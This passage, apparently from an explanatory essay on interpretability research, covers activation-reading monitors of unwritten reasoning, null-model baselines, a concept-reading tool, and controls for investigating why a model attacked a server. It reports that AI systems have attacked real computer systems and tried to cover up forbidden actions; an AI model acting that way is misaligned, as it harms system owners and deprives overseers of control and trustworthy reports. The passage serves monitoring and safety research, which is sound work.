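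On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable components in order to explain them completely. It now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that read the activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

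Null models are important for monitors of unwritten reasoning, which are useful only if they detect something that isn't already in the text. A random network given the same text contains no other information, so a probe that does equally well on it is only detecting information in the text. A good text classifier is an even harder baseline to beat, because random layers make that information harder to extract.

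Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading concepts from activations. It gives little weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings, then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than its predecessors. Such filtering is sensible, but it also makes the output look cleaner, so users need to test the tool on cases where they already know the right concept.

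Investigating a single incident raises the same problem as the salmon study. Suppose an investigator searches a dictionary of 73,728 features, the size that Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma, for anything that might explain why a model attacked a server. If one irrelevant feature in 1,000 looks relevant by coincidence, the search will find about 74 of them. The investigator can test a candidate by suppressing it, rerunning the situation many times and counting the attacks. Repeating the same number of runs with randomly chosen features suppressed equally strongly would show how much of any change in the number of attacks comes from merely disturbing the network.
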